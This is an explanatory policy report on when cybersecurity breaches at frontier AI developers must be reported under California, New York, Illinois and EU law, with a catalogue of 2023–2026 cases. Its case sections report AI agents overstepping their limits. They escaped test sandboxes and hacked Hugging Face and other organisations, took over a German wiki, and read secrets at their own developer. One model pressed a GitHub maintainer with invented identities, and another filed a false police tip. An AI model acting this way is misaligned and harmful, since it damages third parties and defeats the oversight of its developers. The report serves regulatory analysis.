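# When a Cybersecurity Breach at an AI Developer Counts as a Safety Incident

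## Security breaches, safety incidents and the duty to report them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring them to report certain safety incidents to a government body. Other laws, written without AI in mind, require many kinds of organisation to tell authorities, customers or investors about security breaches. An AI developer can suffer an ordinary breach, as a bank or a hospital can. It can also be involved in breaches with no close parallel elsewhere, where someone steals a powerful AI model or such a model is the intruder. Legislators, regulators and researchers disagree about which of these events the new safety laws should cover.

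### Breach and incident

A security breach is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads or copies data they have no right to, integrity when someone tampers with data or software, and availability when someone stops a system from working for its authorized users. An intruder who downloads a company's customer records has breached confidentiality, even if the company's products keep working.

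A safety incident is harm, or a risk of harm, that comes from what an AI model does or enables people to do. It can happen without a security breach. For example, a chatbot might give a user the wrong dose for a medicine, and the user might take it and become ill.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering accidents and unintended behaviour and security covering deliberate attacks. They compare the difference to sending a message. A checksum (a short number that the sender computes from the message and the recipient computes again) will show whether noise on the line has garbled the text. But it is useless against an attacker who rewrites the message, because she can compute a new checksum to match. The sender needs cryptography and a secret key to guard against her. The message is altered in both cases, but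 the remedy depends on whether someone altered it deliberately.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident by its effects, as any event that caused or could have caused harm. It treats security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, as a separate type and excludes them from the study, though it acknowledges that the types can be related.

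Some events are clearly both security breaches and safety incidents. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it, where the breach causes the safety failure. An event in July 2026 is harder to classify. Agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI's models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The intrusion was a breach by any definition, but it was also a case of OpenAI's product doing something nobody had told it to do. The adversaries Lin and colleagues list are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, all of them people, so a test based on the attacker's intent gives no clear answer when the attacker is a model. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reported that some saw the event as a "routine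 cybersecurity incident" and others as a "major alignment concern", alignment being the match between what a model pursues and what its developers intended.

### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that changes during training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). In practice the weights are a set of computer files, and anyone who has them can run the model with enough suitable chips and fairly ordinary software.

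Copying a model's weights creates a different danger from copying a customer list, though neither copy can be reliably recalled. A copied customer list mostly endangers the people on it, through fraud, unwanted contact or embarrassment. The company can warn them, and they can change their passwords. Anyone with a copy of the weights has a working version of the product, and can run it without the developer's checks on who is using it, records of what they ask, filters on dangerous requests, or power to close an account.

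The danger has limits. A thief needs expensive hardware and some skill to use a stolen model, which loses some of its value as better ones appear. Some developers also publish their models' weights (such models are called open-weight), leaving no secret to steal. But when a developer has kept a model's weights private because of what the model can do, theft removes most of the safeguards at once.

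### Who gets in, and to what

An outside intrusion is unauthorised access to a developer's systems, models or suppliers, whether by outsiders or insiders. Many such intrusions may have nothing to do with AI. The intruder may take payroll records, staff messages, source code or model weights, and how close the intrusion comes to being a safety matter depends largely on what was taken.

Outsiders can also reach a restricted model without taking its weights. Developers limit access to some models to staff or chosen partners, because the models are unfinished or because the developer judges them too dangerous for wide release. Someone who obtains a partner's login can send requests to such a model. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can cut off the intruder's access and, if it has kept records, see what the intruder asked for. It can't undo whatever the intruder has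 already learned. This is a form of outside intrusion, but it needs separate treatment because a reporting law worded around access to weights may well not cover it.

A model-caused intrusion occurs when a developer's own AI model gains unauthorised access to someone's systems without a person telling it to. This excludes cases where a criminal directs a chatbot to help him rob a bank, because a person chose the target. The victim of a model-caused intrusion is often a company with no part in the developer's work, and it may not know at first what kind of intruder it is dealing with. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, suggests that such events are no longer rare. It refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

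The categories can combine. If a model copied its own weights to a computer elsewhere, that would be a model-caused exfiltration (exfiltration means copying data out of the systems where it belongs).

### The parts of a reporting duty

Any law that requires reports must specify who has to report, what event triggers the duty, when the report is due, who receives it, what it must contain, and who may see it afterwards. California's law is one example.

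The duty there falls on frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, which also have over $500 million in annual revenue, have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The reporting duty covers only incidents involving a model above the computing threshold. LawAI's legal commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies this limit as a weakness, because public data do not show whether the internal OpenAI model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above the threshold. LawAI would attach the duty to the developer, so that it covered incidents involving any of the developer's general-purpose models.

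A law can also invite reports from people other than the developer, and California must accept them from members of the public. Wei and Heim support this approach with an example from aviation. One estimate is that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are recorded in the US aviation regulator's systems. Most of those reports come through one central channel, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the records and add detail to another 7%. When an AI model causes an intrusion, the victim may know about it before the developer does. For example, Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents had caused it.

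The reporting trigger is the condition that must be met before the duty to report arises, and most of the disagreement is about this trigger. It has two components, the type of event and how far the danger has progressed. Wei and Heim describe the second as a sequence. A hazard is a flaw in a system, such as a gap in the barrier around a test environment. It becomes a situation once the flawed system comes into contact with the outside world, for instance when a capable model starts work behind that barrier. If the model gets out, the event is a near miss if it does no damage and a harm event if it does. A law may set its trigger at any of these points, and may base it on an observable fact (a person copied the weights) or on a judgement (the event shows that a catastrophe has become more likely). LawAI prefers observable facts, arguing that a developer cannot make the judgement with confidence.

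California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to report to a suitable authority, such as the police. When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer discovers in March that a model was stolen and learns in May that somebody has used it to injure people. If the law defines the incident by the injury, the reporting period arguably starts in May. Recommendations that the governor released in November 2026 would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but they are proposals for the legislature and have not changed the law.

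Reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, and reports in the EU go to the European Commission's AI Office. The Californian report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was related to the developer's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that in a case like Hugging Face, such a report would not show how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the developer took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings. They suggest that where reporting quickly would interfere with containing the damage, the law could require a bare notice at once and a full account later.

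California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised annual summary. LawAI objects that the state is not allowed to share a report with other developers exposed to the same failure. But developers will write more freely about a weakness if they don't expect competitors or attackers to read about it.

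Whoever designs a reporting system must choose what the reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish learning, which helps everyone prevent a repeat, from accountability, which makes someone answer for the harm. They reviewed nine industries with established reporting, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and concluded that few systems serve both aims because the two require conflicting designs. For example, a voluntary scheme meant for learning will fail if people expect to be fined for reporting their mistakes.

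### Why governments want reports, and what depends on the label

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Before any of the state laws existed, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argued that managing the risks takes current and reliable information, and that the organisations that build and deploy the systems have much of it. The gap may be growing. Arnold and Llerena expect that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than those on sale and may run with fewer safeguards, so the first sign of a new danger is likely to appear where no outsider can see it.

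Incident reports also help governments decide when to legislate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that legislates early may fix bad rules in place, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Reports of real events supply some of the missing evidence. Wei and Heim add that checks before a model's release will not catch everything, and that volunteer-run databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to learn from them.

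More reporting still has drawbacks, and a badly designed duty to report can even reduce what a company learns about its own models. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, with no minimum standard for the assessment. The company then has a reason to assess less carefully or not at all.

In practice, how an event is classified determines whether the safety authority hears of it. Arnold and Llerena concluded that American state law arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI made it public anyway and, according to LawAI, also reported it to the EU's AI Office. Events outside the definition of a safety incident also need not appear in California's annual summary, so a legislator relying on it could mistake a year of serious breaches for a quiet one. If an event counts only as a security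 breach, the people who hear about it may be customers whose data leaked or investors whose shares may fall, and they have little use for details of how a model behaved.

California is reconsidering which incidents AI developers must report. The current law "sets a high bar" for reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026, the governor asked state agencies how to extend the law to cases where a developer loses control of a model. The agencies' November recommendations included wider incident reporting.

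There are four main views on when an AI developer should have to report a breach. The first is that a breach becomes a reportable safety incident only when it leads to injury, death or damage on a very large scale. The second is that a serious breach is enough, even if no one is harmed. The third is that existing security law is enough, and an AI developer should give the same notices after a breach as any other company. Arnold and Llerena hold the fourth view, that reporting should depend on what an event reveals about risk. Under this view, a developer would have to report even a harmless event if it changed what governments or the public understood about the danger.

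## Breaches involving AI developers from 2023 to 2026, and who was told

Reporting requirements changed during this period. In 2023 neither the United States nor the European Union required AI developers to report safety incidents. The EU's duty for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's followed on January 1, 2026. California's duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most breach-notification laws cover personal data, not model weights or research plans.

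### Intrusions by people

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. By its account, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The known harm is a loss of trade secrets, and outsiders have no good way to judge how serious the loss was.

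OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. No law clearly required them to do more. But the decision depended on the company's own judgement of who the hacker was, and nobody outside the company could question it for about 15 months.

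Some OpenAI employees began warning internally about poor security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself.

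In November 2025 an attacker breached Mixpanel, a company that supplied OpenAI with web analytics, and copied a dataset about users of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies connect their software to its models. The dataset held names, email addresses, approximate locations and technical details such as the type of browser. OpenAI told customers in a notice that it held no conversations, passwords or payment details. The main danger was phishing, where a fraudster uses personal details to make a fake message convincing.

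Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI announced the breach the next day, began notifying affected customers, and stopped using Mixpanel. Whether the law required OpenAI to notify customers depended partly on where they lived. EU data-protection law covers names and email addresses, but makes an exception for breaches unlikely to put people at risk. California's breach law applies to more sensitive combinations, such as a name with a Social Security number. The AI safety laws did not apply, because nothing in the dataset would help anyone run or misuse a model.

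A breach at a different supplier helped outsiders reach a restricted model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected organisations because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Members of a private online forum began using it the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model using that member's credentials, together with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up.

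The forum members could send requests to Mythos Preview, but no one has reported that they obtained its weights. They showed Bloomberg News screenshots and a live demonstration to prove they had access. Bloomberg's source said that they had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The evidence that they had access is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did nothing harmful with it. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said that China had already breached the model too. He inferred this from how easily the forum members had gained access and offered no direct evidence.

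Anthropic was investigating by April 21, when Bloomberg published its story. In a statement in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the company said it was looking into "a report" of access through a vendor and had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The phrase "a report" suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic learned of the access from outsiders. The statement was interim, and that week's coverage does not include the outcome of the investigation or mention any report to a regulator. California's law was in force but probably did not require a report, because there was no known death, injury or catastrophe.

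A more recent case involves an insider. On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reported that a court filing alleges he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI disclosed the device that month. The charge is unproven, and this kind of spying could happen at any company with valuable secrets.

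### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face later concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests, as IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

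The agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents also broke into OpenAI itself, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

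No one has reported any injuries. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

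OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and breaking the rules by reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

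None of these signs showed that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after it ended. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It did not know which model the agent used, and suggested that it might be a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model without restrictions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. On July 19 another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its research systems. On July 20 the two companies compared their findings and realised that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations.

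California's Attorney General has since sued OpenAI, and his account of these days is less favourable to the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says its own monitoring raised the alarm on July 19. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the July 19 alert was about activity inside OpenAI, and nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. OpenAI needed evidence from Hugging Face to learn what its agents had done, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were without OpenAI's evidence.

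OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection on July 20 and the public on July 21. It also notified the maker of the software whose flaws the agents had exploited, and started contacting the services where the agents had entered accounts. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement by July 16.

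The first public statement left out the number of servers affected and the agents' access to OpenAI's own secrets, which became public only in the August report. A 15-day reporting deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on August 4, about three weeks before OpenAI published its full account. The deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the attack, if counted from the June 27 alert.

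California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, though the company did file a report with the EU's AI Office. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, a former employee of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that most AI regulation does not cover models used only inside the company that built them. California's law does cover some internal use, but a company must report an incident only if it meets the law's test of harm.

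### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German website that volunteers edit together and turned it into a message board for other agents. *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Reuters broke the story, relying on a research publication and two people familiar with the episode. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on the weekend of September 5 and 6, describing it as unintended behaviour by its models. The public accounts describe misuse of the site but do not mention stolen data or injuries, or say when OpenAI first knew.

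On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but did not say when. The company may have filed it before the press coverage or in response to it. The filing doesn't show that EU law required a report, since a developer may report an event out of caution. OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour when it occurs during training, testing or use.

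On June 18 an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public-facing government site with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records the government's statement that the agent accessed no personal information. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government sites that month, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both statements can be true, because a government may hold unpublished aggregate statistics.

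OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the agent entered the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long. How fair the complaint is depends on when OpenAI found out, which is not public. A late discovery would suggest poor monitoring, while an early one would mean that OpenAI knew for weeks without telling the government. The law does not appear to have required earlier notice. Australia's data-breach scheme covers personal information, and nobody has reported an injury that would bring the event within California's law.

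### Breaches during outside testing

Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had received a fictional scenario and instructions to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but they attacked real systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It contacted the three organisations but did not name them publicly, so outsiders can't check its account with the victims. With no reported deaths or injuries, California's law probably did not require a report.

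Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google confirmed on September 18, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The start-up Irregular was running the tests in both cases and had also overseen tests behind incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. He said that Irregular had set up the barriers around the tests incorrectly, and that the models had not subverted them. Lahav has an interest in describing the fault as simple and already fixed, and he has published few technical details. If he is right, these models did not have to defeat working barriers to get out, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit an unknown flaw to do so before the Hugging Face attack. The hacked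 organisations suffered unauthorised access either way.

In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model targeted a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed. AISI and Anthropic published their findings on October 23. When Anthropic reran the test from a particular point in the record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its general-release models. The event was a near miss on Wei and Heim's scale, but the reruns suggest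 that the model's behavior was not a chance result.

On July 18 a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Associated Press reported that the tip went to spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic disclosed the submission on October 9. The form was open to the public, so the submission was a fault in the model's behaviour and not a security breach.

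### Cases that stayed private

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that there are many more cases than have been made public. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, and sued on November 16, claiming that the company had misled the public and created a public nuisance. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint counts only 27 incidents that OpenAI had publicly reported by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK. An agent can escape its controls without breaking into anyone's systems, so the 80 cases may not all have been successful attacks.

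The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the company supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI, however, told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that its effort to address the problem had been "extensive and transparent", and that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

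Some of the unpublished cases may involve personal data. According to Inc. Russia's Russian-language summary of the complaint, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and in some cases the agents had reached employees' personal data. This is a second-hand account of an allegation. If it is accurate, breach-notification laws might apply to events that the AI safety laws miss.

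Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and other losses of control. It lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a model that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The complaint cites news articles for several of its examples, so it adds little independent evidence that they happened.

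Journalists, victims and governments have often announced these events before the developers did. The New York Times revealed the 2023 break-in, Bloomberg reported the access to Mythos Preview, and Reuters reported the wiki episode. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach, and Albanese announced the entry to the Medicare portal. Among the main cases, developers were the first to disclose only the Mixpanel breach and Anthropic's three intrusions. Outside researchers have found other cases. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June, though it could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

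These cases can't show how often breaches happen or which developer has the most, because a company that reviews its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never checks. In July, KQED warned that silence from other developers did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Google's model had already hacked three companies by then, but the public did not hear of it for another two months. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of model weights, but some thefts may still have happened, since a thief has every reason to keep quiet and the developer may not have noticed.

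The table lists the main cases. "Probably not" in the last column is an interpretation of the law based on the known facts, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

| Case | What the intruder reached | Known harm | When the developer knew | Whom it told, and when | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messaging, early 2023 | Staff discussions about the design of its technology | Loss of trade secrets | By April 2023 | Staff and board by April 2023; the press told the public in July 2024 | No clear duty; no AI safety reporting law yet |
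| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and technical details of API users | Risk of phishing | Received the affected data on November 25 | Public on November 26; customers from then on | Depends partly on where customers lived |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model; no known access to weights | None known | By April 21 | Confirmed an investigation to the press on April 21 | Probably not |
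| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 41 servers, credentials, four code repositories, five customer datasets | Clean-up costs; no known injuries | Warning signs from May; link to the attack on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20; public on July 21; also law enforcement and the EU | California: probably not. EU: OpenAI reported it |
| German wiki, spring 2026 | Control of a website that volunteers edit | Misuse of the site | Not public | EU by September 7; public on September 5–6, after press reports | Unsettled; OpenAI reported it to the EU |
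| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Aggregate health data | No known access to personal information | Not public | Australian government on September 10; Albanese told the public on September 24 | No clear duty |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April 2026 | Systems of three unnamed organisations | Malicious software ran on 15 systems; no known injuries | During a review that ended by July 30 | The organisations, date not public; public on July 30 | California: probably not |

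## The view that a breach counts only when people are harmed

On the known facts, California's SB 53 probably did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face or of the forum members' use of Claude Mythos Preview. The law requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". With one exception, a breach meets that definition only after it has injured or killed someone or caused a catastrophe. New York and Illinois have copied the definition into laws that take effect on January 1, 2027.

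The definition reflects the view that safety reports are for telling the state about breaches that have done serious harm, and that the rest should be left to developers and ordinary security law. California's legislators arrived at this position partly by bargaining with the bill's opponents, but it can also be defended on its merits.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site:

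- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

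A spy could therefore copy a frontier model's complete weights without causing a critical safety incident. The theft becomes one if it leads to even a single minor injury. But the developer has to learn that its stolen model played a part, which may be difficult because a thief runs the model on his own computers, where the developer keeps no records.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain acts with no meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks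 and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes some risks, such as those from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

These conditions leave out some very large harms. Suppose a thief steals a model and directs it, step by step, through a cyberattack that costs a group of banks $2 billion but injures nobody. The theft has not led to an injury. The losses exceed the $1 billion figure, but a human supervised the attack throughout, so it arguably falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer might therefore not have to report either the theft or the attack.

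SB 53's emergency rule does little to fill this gap. It sets a 24-hour reporting deadline when a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the reporting section on Counsel Stack sets out. Read literally, the rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that terrorists had stolen its weights and were about to use them, the rule would not apply until the theft had injured someone, though the developer would presumably call the police anyway.

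Legislators may have expected the rule to reach further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, gives the example of developers discovering that their model had helped develop a bioweapon, which they would have to report to law enforcement immediately. The example probably does not fit the definition, because an unused weapon has not yet hurt anyone.

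### How the harm condition entered the bill

The harm condition for stolen weights was a late addition to SB 53. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on July 16, 2025, any unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights was a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was harmed. By September 5, legislators had added the words "that results in death or bodily injury".

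They narrowed two other categories over the same period. In July, a loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", even if it injured nobody, and deception by a model counted without any sign that a catastrophe had become more likely.

Legislators widened the definition of catastrophic risk in one way and narrowed it in another. They lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But the July draft had included models that assist in a cyberattack, while the final text covers a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. Under the July draft, the developer in the bank example would have had to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it, whatever the thief did next.

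The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits. The committee presented the harm condition as a concession and did not argue that thefts that injure no one are unimportant.

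SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Developers face a penalty if they do not follow their framework. The law therefore treats the protection of weights as a safety matter, but it usually does not require developers to report when that protection fails.

### The same definition in three states

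New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. She complained that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to the amended Act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. Like California's law, her proposal gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if the incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders got the deadline cut to 72 hours and required developers to report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. But they accepted California's four categories of incident, which appear almost word for word in the amending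 bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, applies the 2028 dates to safety frameworks and audits but not to incident reports.

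| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | Any of the four categories | The same four categories | The same four categories |
| Clock | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
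| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description (May 2026 version) |
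| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $3 million per violation, according to Carahsoft |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also lists the Illinois deadline and recipients. The Illinois penalty is less certain because the figure comes from a technology vendor's summary, Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In California and New York, all frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large frontier developers face a penalty for failing to do so.

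The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois lowers how sure a developer must be that an incident has happened, but it does not change what counts as an incident. A New York developer that was certain someone had stolen its weights would still have no duty to report the theft until it had reason to believe the theft had hurt somebody, so the shorter deadline would not apply before then.

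The choice of agency may also matter. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. It may be better placed than an emergency-management agency to judge a technical account of a breach.

### The case for waiting for harm

California's Office of Emergency Services has defended the narrow definition. SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", a spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. AI developers deal with fraudulent emails, stolen passwords and faulty software, as other large companies do. Officials would learn little about the dangers of AI from frequent reports of such problems, and might miss a serious report among them.

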